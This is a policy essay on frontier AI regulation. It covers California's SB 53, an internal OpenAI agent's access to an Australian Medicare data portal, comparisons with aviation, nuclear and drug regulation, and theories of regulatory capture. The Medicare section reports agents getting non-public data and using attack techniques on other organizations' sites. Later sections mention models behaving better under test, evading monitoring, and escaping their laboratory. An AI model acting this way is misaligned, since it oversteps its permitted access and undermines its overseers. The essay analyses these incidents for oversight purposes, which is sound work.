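SB 53 is the only one of the state laws that was in force during 2026, so only it has a compliance record. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. In May, OpenAI had published a framework promising to rate each new model from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings.

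OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, though it had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework instead. For cyber offence, this looks like a dispute about paperwork, because OpenAI had already given Astra its highest danger rating. The dispute is more serious for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. OpenAI may therefore have skipped the assessment most relevant to its own incidents that summer.

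If the Midas Project is right about all three violations, the most OpenAI could pay for them is $3 million. OpenAI could also legally avoid similar violations in future by changing its framework, which SB 53 allows as long as the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore withdraw an inconvenient promise, and the state can no longer enforce it. New York's higher penalties for repeat violations wouldn't prevent this.

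California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, after the Hugging Face attack, and later subpoenaed the company for details about its models' security and risks (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). A subpoena can get information that the reporting rules missed, but this one arrived more than two months after the attack. An investigation that slow can't stop an incident in progress, though it can lead to penalties or inform the next law.

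Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the text of SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It did not examine compliance with the law. The result depends on the choice of principles, but it fits what happened later that year.

### The Medicare breach

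Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs an incident in Australia from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

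OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* tells the public to report cyber-attacks on a form run by the Australian Signals Directorate, not through that page. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

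| Period | Length | What was happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 days | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the agency |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 days | The news travelled through the Australian government |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI itself had recorded the breach, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that part.

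The incident was also hard to judge. OpenAI told the agency that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records or personal information. Martin (2026) then reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the site's own code directed visitors to a guest entrance that needed no login, so the agent may have just followed that direction. Services Australia confirmed a vulnerability on September 15, but that doesn't settle whether the agent hacked in, because a server that runs strangers' instructions is insecure whether or not getting in takes any skill.

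The evidence about other targets is clearer. Martin also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, linked the same groups of agents to real attack techniques in May and June, such as inserting commands into database queries. The agents were trying to retrieve ordinary data for tasks unrelated to hacking. So even if the Medicare portal was open to anyone, OpenAI had agents attacking other organizations' websites and didn't know it.

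Here is what each duty would probably have changed, had it applied:

- Safety frameworks: very little. SB 53 was already in force and required OpenAI to describe how it managed catastrophic risks from internal use. It did not require anyone to watch internal agents as they worked. A company could put that promise in its framework, and it might have saved most of the 54 days.
- Incident reporting: nothing under the current definitions, because nobody died or was injured. If the breach had counted, and the clock had started on August 12, California's deadline would have fallen on August 27 and New York's on August 15, instead of the actual notice on September 10. But the report would have gone to a state office. SB 53 lets California pass reports to its own agencies and the federal government, and doesn't mention foreign ones. Under the EU's Act the report would have gone to Brussels, and access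 to unpublished statistics probably wouldn't have qualified as a serious incident.
- Audits: possibly something. A good auditor might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its internal agents closely, but an annual audit would have had to come before June to help.
- Pre-release approval: nothing, because OpenAI was using the agent internally.
- Liability: little. The agent did no obvious damage that a court could put a price on.
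- A limit on pace: perhaps a little, by giving OpenAI's staff more time to review what their agents were doing.

Two duties that SB 53 lacks would have helped more: monitoring models during training and evaluation, which OpenAI itself proposed, and telling the victim promptly. By September 30, OpenAI had sent notices about its models' behaviour to 100 outside organizations, according to Duball, so this was a common problem. Fortune (2026) reported that after an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents had turned a German wiki into a message board for tips on cheating in tests, the company argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. OpenAI promised to share its own reporting framework, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026).

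A report's contents matter as well as its date. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the agent had hacked anything. SB 53's form would not have helped them, because it requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved.

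A breach of a statistics portal is far from a catastrophe, but the 54 days are worrying because an agent doing something much worse might have had just as long.

### Models that the rules do not reach

SB 53 is a transparency law, but it also covers some internal use of AI models. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. Summaries are due every three months, though a developer can propose a different schedule, and a developer that has made no assessment does not have to send one. The more detailed public reports are due only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. The EU's duties likewise apply mainly to models on the market.

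This gap will grow if companies do more of their riskiest work with unreleased models. A developer whose AI systems were designing their own successors might go through several generations before releasing one. Ziosi lists such recursive self-improvement among the problems California has yet to deal with.

Developers of open-weight models have the same duties before release as other developers, but once people have downloaded a model, no authority can act in time. SB 53 probably doesn't cover a person who downloads a frontier model and strips out its safeguards, either, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power used in training, and that person has used very little. Preventing a catastrophe with these models therefore depends almost entirely on testing before release. The tests have to show what the model can do once somebody has removed its safeguards, but SB 53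 leaves that to the developer.

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer isn't limited to American companies, and the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market. But California would struggle to collect a penalty from a foreign company with no assets in the United States. The EU can threaten to exclude a company from its market, which works on a company that wants European customers but not on one that gives its model away.

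Which companies a rule must bind depends on the danger. If the danger is that an American developer's model will escape from its laboratory, American rules can address the whole problem, whatever Chinese companies do. If the danger is that criminals will use a model to build weapons, a rule that binds only the leading companies works until a developer it doesn't bind catches up, which may not take long. OpenAI released o1, its first model to "think" at length before answering, in September 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by July 2025 nearly every other frontier company had copied the approach, including China's DeepSeek. Even a short delay is useful if defenders spend it fixing vulnerabilities.

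### When thresholds stop tracking danger

A law on frontier models must define which models it covers. California sets the threshold at 10^26 operations in training, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often use rough proxies, but think training compute is becoming a worse one. Models like o1 improve when they have more computing power to think with after training, and a training threshold doesn't count that power. OpenAI's o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below California's threshold.

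Even counting the operations is hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing power it used to generate artificial training data, or a failed training run that it had to restart. In their hardest case, a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train an equally capable model below the threshold. The law would cover only the first model, although the second might be just as dangerous.

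As computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will also come to cover too many models, and regulators will spend their time on ordinary ones that are no longer near the frontier.

Both laws partly address this. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. The European law is therefore better able to cover a dangerous small model, but someone has to notice the model before the Commission can designate it.

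### Models, uses or companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather avoid the problem by applying the law to companies. A company would be covered once its yearly spending on AI research, or on computing power, passed a certain amount. The rules would apply to its activities as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and whether it watches for sabotage by insiders.

The main alternative to rules on models or companies is to regulate uses. Britain took this approach in 2022, when the government told existing regulators to govern how people use AI, not the technology itself. This works for any model, including a foreign or open-weight one. A medical regulator can set conditions for an AI system in a hospital regardless of who trained it. But someone building a weapon doesn't answer to a regulator, and no Australian hospital or bank was using the agent that got into the Medicare portal.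 *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes adding a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that rules on uses are lighter for industry, because the cost of compliance can put customers off AI altogether.

For catastrophic risk, I think aiming at companies is the best of the three.

A rule triggered by a company's spending would cover internal agents and unreleased prototypes, which caused the worst incidents of 2026, and it wouldn't depend on counting operations. SB 53 takes this approach only in part. Its framework duties apply only to a company that has both trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in a year. A rich company with efficient models can escape them, and so can a company with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell. A spending trigger would catch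 both. Under SB 53, a frontier developer below the revenue line still has to report incidents, but the law's $1 million penalty applies only to developers above it.

This approach works only while dangerous models are expensive to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the frontier in 2025, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a system. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Once a small company or a criminal group can afford such a model, rules for a handful of large developers won't be enough. Governments would then have to rely more on the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

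## What other dangerous industries show

Frontier AI laws are too new to have a record of preventing disasters. Aviation, nuclear power and medicines have had binding safety rules for decades, and a single mistake in any of them can kill many people. All three became safer, but it's harder to say how much regulation contributed and what it cost.

### Aviation

From 1968 to 1977, one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight. From 2018 to 2022, one died for every 13.7 million, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, which covers work by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. The risk of death per boarding fell by a factor of about 39, even though the later period includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

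Barnett also credits better technology and training, but didn't measure how much each factor contributed. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* puts the fatal accident rate of the newest generation of airliners at about a third of the previous generation's. But some of that technology is on every airliner because the law requires it. In 1986 an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Congress then required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots of a coming collision.

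Comparisons between countries are better evidence. In 2018–22, passengers in the countries with the worst safety records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the countries with the best. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same aircraft, so most of the gap probably comes from how airlines, airports and governments operate. Government oversight is only part of the difference, because richer countries can also afford better runways and more training.

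In the 1920s, American aircraft makers and airlines asked for federal safety rules because crashes were frightening customers away, and Congress passed the first such law in 1926.

Since then the rules have improved largely through accident investigation. The Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flying, requires the country where an aircraft crashes to investigate. In the United States the National Transportation Safety Board does this, but it can't write rules or punish anyone. It works out the causes from wreckage, flight recorders and interviews, then sends recommended changes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules and can ground aircraft. Because the two bodies are separate, the investigators are free to blame the regulator.

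The industry also learns from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood their clearance to land. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The FAA then set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA runs the system.

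Governments don't always do what the treaty requires. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that governments had completed only 63% of accident investigation reports from 2019 to 2023 as required. The figure was 19% for Africa, which had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA must approve an airliner before it can carry passengers, so aviation already has the kind of licensing that some people want for AI. But the FAA doesn't have the staff to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. Regulators in other countries do the same. The manufacturer is supposed to handle routine items while the FAA's engineers concentrate on new or safety-critical ones.

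By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. This included the plans covering MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. MCAS could act on a faulty reading from a single sensor, and pilots were largely unaware that it existed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the danger got past the FAA:

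- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees acting for the FAA agreed.
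- In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Hours later it got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who gave permission didn't know about the redesign.
- In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 another one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

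Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare its customers the cost of simulator training. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they perceived "undue pressure".

The House report, written by Democratic staff, called the FAA's failure regulatory capture. The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found that Boeing's arrangements did not make these employees independent enough, but also that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The second finding is worrying too, because it means Boeing could keep the test pilot's result from the FAA without breaking a rule.

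Before the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing had detected the danger and the FAA had the authority to act, but the information didn't reach the FAA. Before the second, the FAA had both but acted too late. An approval requirement gives a regulator strong legal power, but it offers little protection if the company decides which results the regulator sees. AI developers run most of the tests on their own models, so a licensing law for AI would start with the same weakness.

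In 2019 the FAA took over from Boeing the final safety check on each new MAX, and in December 2020 Congress tightened the law on aircraft certification. The FAA later tested whether it could trust Boeing with the check again by having Boeing and FAA inspectors issue the safety certificates in alternate weeks. Over eight months both found similar production quality, and the FAA gave the job back to Boeing in July (FAA, 2026). Approving the design of the next version, the MAX-7, took almost a decade, and the FAA did or directly reviewed much of the safety-critical work.

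### Nuclear power

Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Public hearings in 1972 and 1973 showed that several of the AEC's own experts doubted whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work as claimed. In 1974 Congress split the commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

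The conflict matters for AI because CAISI, which tests frontier models for the US government, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry. But separating the two roles isn't enough. The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and many of its habits. Congress removed promotion from the FAA's main duties in 1996, two decades before the agency certified the 737 MAX.

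In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both knew about the incident, but nobody gave the operators at Three Mile Island a clear warning.

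A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the NRC had concentrated on equipment and neglected the people who operated it. The NRC then required better training, control rooms and emergency plans.

The utilities also founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. The public doesn't see the grades, but chief executives hear them in front of one another, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that this kind of self-regulation worked because an accident at any plant could have ruined the whole industry.

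INPO also worked because the NRC could shut plants down. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the utility replaced its top management only after that. AI companies have a similar shared interest in avoiding a disaster, but no regulator has the power to close one of them down.

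American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s, partly because they break down less often. None has melted down since Three Mile Island.

Critics say that safety rules achieved this by making new plants too expensive to build. After 1979 utilities had to redesign half-built reactors, and every year of delay added interest payments. However, costs had been rising quickly before the accident. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributed over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. Some of that supervision was there to satisfy regulators, so regulation could still be partly responsible. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and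 Nordhaus, 2016) found much smaller increases in many other countries, and falling costs in some. It therefore seems possible to regulate reactors without making them as expensive as American ones.

To the extent that regulation did stop nuclear plants from opening, it caused deaths from air pollution, because fossil fuels were burned instead. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels. The harm from cancelling a reactor is hard to see because no commission investigates deaths from coal smoke. Overcautious AI rules could do similar damage, equally hard to see, if they held up medical research.

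### Medicines

American drug regulation began with a 1906 law that let the government inspect drugs and remove them only after they went on sale. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

Today a company tests a drug on animals, then on a small group of people to check for basic toxicity, and then on larger groups of patients to see whether it is safe and works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows the trials as they happen and decides at the end whether the company can sell the drug. It can later order further studies, change the label or withdraw the drug.

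Drug regulation's best-known success came from delaying an approval. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. While she held out, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. About 10,000 babies were affected worldwide, but fewer than 20 cases are known in the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

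Delaying a good drug harms patients who need it. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and the law may not have caused the whole decline. But patients who die waiting for a good drug are hard to identify, so an agency gets less blame for their deaths than for the victims of a bad drug.

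To speed up drug reviews, Congress has let the FDA charge companies fees since 1992, in return for meeting deadlines. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and fees pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, but the FDA negotiates the programme's goals with the industry every five years, which gives companies a say in how their regulator works. The deadlines may also harm safety. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data.

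### Whether drug approval fits frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined in *An FDA for AI?* whether the same system would work for frontier models. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing plus a regulator's power to reject a product based on the results. Each part strengthens the other. Companies test more carefully because they need approval, and those with other products on the way want to keep the regulator's trust.

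That incentive should also work on AI developers, who release new models often. Regulation would also be easier because few companies can afford to train frontier models, and training takes so much computing power that data centre owners could notice an undeclared project. The other conditions for approval look less favourable.

| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
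| A fixed product | A molecule stays the same | Developers and users can alter a model and change its risks |
| Tests that measure the danger | Decades of data on harms such as liver damage | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Tests that the regulator can see | Companies register trials with the FDA | Developers can keep many of their tests private |
| Control over unapproved products | Doctors, pharmacies and insurers mostly avoid them | Anyone can run an open-weight model, including a foreign one |

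Developing AI is also more dangerous than developing drugs. An unsuccessful drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model, and the Hugging Face attack showed that such a model can break into other companies' computers. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) suggests requiring separate licences for the data centre, the training and the release. That would bring unreleased models under the rules, but licensing would still depend on tests.

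Carpenter and Ezell worry most that tests of AI models could miss dangers. A drug reviewer knows roughly what can go wrong and can estimate how often it will, but testers who try to make an AI model misbehave cover only the situations they think of. Financial regulators had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

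Enforcing the tests also takes people. In 2022 American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners, while Pour Demain recommended 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI in Europe. Even the FDA doesn't always get the studies it asks for. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier models may not exist yet but could develop. Drug approval took most of a century to reach its present form, and they think AI regulators could learn what they need to know from lighter rules such as registration and incident reporting. The history of drug regulation also weakens the fear that companies will move to wherever the rules are laxest. European drug regulators used to be less strict than the FDA, but they moved towards the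 American standard, and many observers now consider them stricter.

AI testing has improved since 2024, and OpenAI's evaluations were good enough for the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra based on the results. But they only compared the model with its predecessor and didn't show how likely either one was to cause a catastrophe, which a licensing authority would want to know.

### When the first accident could be the catastrophe

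Airlines operated 38.7 million flights in 2025. At IATA's recent average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, investigators have about seven a year to learn from. The damage from each one is limited, because a crash doesn't cause other aircraft to crash.

A regulator of frontier AI would have far less evidence. If each release has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of *n* safe releases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Thirty safe releases would therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk per release was below about 10%. Showing that it was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 safe releases. This calculation also assumes that every release is equally risky, but later models are more capable than earlier ones.

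Nuclear power has a milder version of the same problem. The United States has run roughly 100 reactors for more than 45 years since Three Mile Island without a meltdown, but by the same calculation, this record shows only that the risk is below about 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year. Engineers therefore estimate how often valves stick, pumps fail and operators make mistakes, and then calculate the probability of each combination that would lead to a meltdown. A 1975 study of this kind drew attention to small leaks and human error, which is roughly what caused the Three Mile Island accident four years later. Nobody has comparable failure rates for AI. Nobody has recorded how often models' attempts to evade monitoring succeed, and the successful attempts would be the hardest to count.

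Near misses are more useful. Like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, the break-ins of 2026 did limited damage. Other developers could have checked their own systems for the same weakness if they had heard about it quickly, so regulators have good reason to pass incident reports on to a developer's competitors. A confidential channel outside the regulator, like the one NASA runs for pilots, might bring in reports that companies would rather not send to an attorney general.

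Near misses help only if there is some warning before the catastrophe, though. That seems likely for cyberattacks, where models have already caused a series of smaller incidents. It's less likely for a biological weapon, because a secret attempt that fails may leave no trace and the first success could start a pandemic. A model good enough at hiding from its developer might produce no near misses at all.

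Approval can still help when tests are poor. Kelsey blocked thalidomide without a test for birth defects. But the evidence that vindicated her came from countries where the drug was already on sale, and a regulator holding back the world's most capable model couldn't learn from its use elsewhere. The regulator could get some of the same benefit by allowing a release in stages, much as drug trials start with a few volunteers. Anthropic did something like this when it restricted access to Mythos. Staged release limits misuse and reveals some faults early, but it doesn't contain a model that escapes during training.

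The 737 MAX case suggests two cheaper precautions. The regulator could require developers to hand over all their safety results, including those they consider unimportant, and government testers could repeat a random sample of the companies' tests. The FAA's arrangement of alternating weeks with Boeing worked in much the same way. Repeating tests would catch a company that ran them badly or misreported the results, but not a danger that the tests themselves miss.

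For those dangers, a licensing law has to decide who bears the burden of proof. If developers must prove a model safe and no test can show it, the regulator will either block everything or approve models on weak evidence. Putting the burden on the government would let almost everything through, because the same weak tests could rarely prove a model dangerous. That still makes sense when mistakes are small and correctable, since the next version of the rule can fix what the first one missed, but the case for putting the burden on the developer is much stronger when a mistake could be irreversible. The losses from cancelled reactors and late drugs are a reason to limit that requirement to the few models whose failure could be catastrophic.

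## What regulatory capture is and how to recognise it

The House report on the Boeing 737 MAX described the FAA's failure as regulatory capture. Critics also use the term for bribery, officials who get on well with the companies they inspect, and almost any rule a company likes. Some of these are serious problems, but others may not be problems at all. An accusation that somebody has captured AI policy therefore means little without a definition of capture and a standard of proof.

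### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

The best-known theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought industries wanted the state to give them cash, limit new competitors, help them against substitute products, and fix prices. Limits on new competitors are often worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in a single new major airline since its creation in 1938.

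Rules with a respectable purpose can also hold back competitors. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to loads of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds, a difference that concern for the roads can't explain.

Voters put up with such rules because each loses so little. Suppose a rule gives five firms $200 million each and costs 150 million adults $8 each. The firms gain $1 billion and the public loses $1.2 billion, so the rule destroys $200 million of value. A firm that spends $20 million on lobbying can expect to profit if this raises the chance of passage by more than 10 percentage points. An hour spent reading the bill may be worth more to an adult than the $8 at stake, and one letter to Congress is unlikely to change the result. Five firms can also agree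 on how to split the cost of a campaign much more easily than 150 million people can. Stigler took this last point from the economist Mancur Olson, according to the economics site ProMarket (2021).

The same arithmetic works against good rules. If a rule costs five firms $200 million each and saves 150 million adults $8 each, it produces a net gain of $200 million, but again only the firms have enough at stake to fight over it. Protection from an AI catastrophe may be worth more than $8 per adult. For example, removing a 0.1% chance of $10 trillion in harm would be worth about $67 per adult, though even that may not be enough to get most people to follow the legislation.

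Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler's argument to AI and expects the big technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. But Stigler's evidence was mixed. His theory explained truck weight limits fairly well. He also used it to predict when states began licensing occupations such as barbering and dentistry, but more than half of those estimates were statistically insignificant. ProMarket's reassessment lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article.

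Stigler also didn't think the largest firms always gain the most from regulation. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Small firms have political influence too, so an industry can capture a rule without its largest firms benefiting most.

### Influence without bribes

In Stigler's theory, industries offer politicians votes and resources such as campaign contributions in exchange for the regulation they want. Later writers looked more closely at how an industry influences the agency that regulates it.

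A firm can capture a regulator by influencing what it reports. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a firm that knows its own costs, an agency that sometimes discovers them, and a Congress that knows only what the agency reports. The agency can hide evidence but can't forge it. If the firm gains *A* from the agency's silence, and a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + *λ*), the firm can offer favours worth at most *A*/(1 + *λ*) to the agency without losing money. The extra cost *λ* arises because bribes risk prosecution and officials value a lavish dinner at less than its price.

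Suppose a firm can do a job for $80 million, but Congress thinks it might cost $100 million and will pay that much to make sure it gets done. If the agency learns the true cost and says nothing, the firm keeps an extra $20 million. With *λ* equal to 1, the firm can offer the agency favours worth up to $10 million. Congress could outbid the firm by rewarding the agency for reporting the true cost. It could also reduce what the firm gains from the agency's silence by paying the firm closer to its actual costs, but the firm would then have less reason to keep them down.

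In Laffont and Tirole's model, an interest group has more power when it benefits from Congress's ignorance. This is a concern for any agency that tests frontier AI models, because legislators can't easily check its results. The model assumes that Congress itself serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification.

Job prospects can also lead to capture, because officials who hope to work for a company later have a reason to go easy on it now. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) reports that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists from 2009 to mid-2010. But banning such moves can deter qualified people from becoming regulators, because those who understand an industry well enough to regulate it are often the people it wants to hire.

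Kwak is more interested in officials who expect no reward. He thinks they are more likely to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or see regularly, and calls this cultural capture. In 2010, staff from a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. When an executive there mistook someone from a bank regulator for one of the bureau's staff, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you."

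Experiments support parts of this account. In one, people who received a "star" after a trivia quiz got better offers in a bargaining game, although the experimenters handed out the stars more or less at random. Industry also has more opportunities to build relationships with regulators. In early 2011 the head of the agency that regulates derivatives said probably more than 90% of its 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations.

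Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when an industry has high status, its staff resemble its regulators, and the issues are technically complex. AI fits that description well. But officials may agree with a lobbyist because they went to university together, because the evidence persuaded them, or both. Kwak conceded in a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), that it's hard to find data that would separate these explanations. The risk of cultural capture is therefore a good reason for an agency to watch whom it hires and meets, but weak grounds for accusing it of capture over any particular decision.

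### Bootleggers and Baptists

In the 1970s the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government. He was surprised that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this by comparison with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they opposed drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

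Such an alliance is powerful because the sincere group supplies a public reason for the law and the self-interested group can supply money. But their interests differ in the details, since Baptists would presumably also welcome a crackdown on bootlegging. So we can learn more from what a rule requires than from who supports it. Yandle mentions that London's weavers got a clause into Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to have the same dimensions. A common size may have helped buyers, but the required size was London's, so London's weavers presumably didn't have to change anything.

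People who fear human extinction and a company that wants fewer rivals could likewise both support licensing for AI. The danger could be real even if the company supported licensing for its own benefit, but that wouldn't justify every condition the company wanted. Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). For example, the theory doesn't establish whether a law would have passed with only the Baptists' support.

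### What would prove capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who also co-wrote the study of drug approval as a model for AI, and the historian David Moss set a much stricter test. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process, or its result, in which an industry intentionally and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

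1. Define the public interest in a way that other people could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Showing that an industry had a motive to influence a regulation, or benefited from it, does not prove capture, since every regulation benefits somebody. Documents can also prove less than they seem to. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected it to adopt the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as evidence of capture, shows only what one lawyer predicted.

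Some famous cases look weaker on this test. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and many writers have blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, report that a search of the historical record found no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. Moss and Carpenter think the Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the closest to a proven case of capture, but they find the evidence of intent inconclusive.

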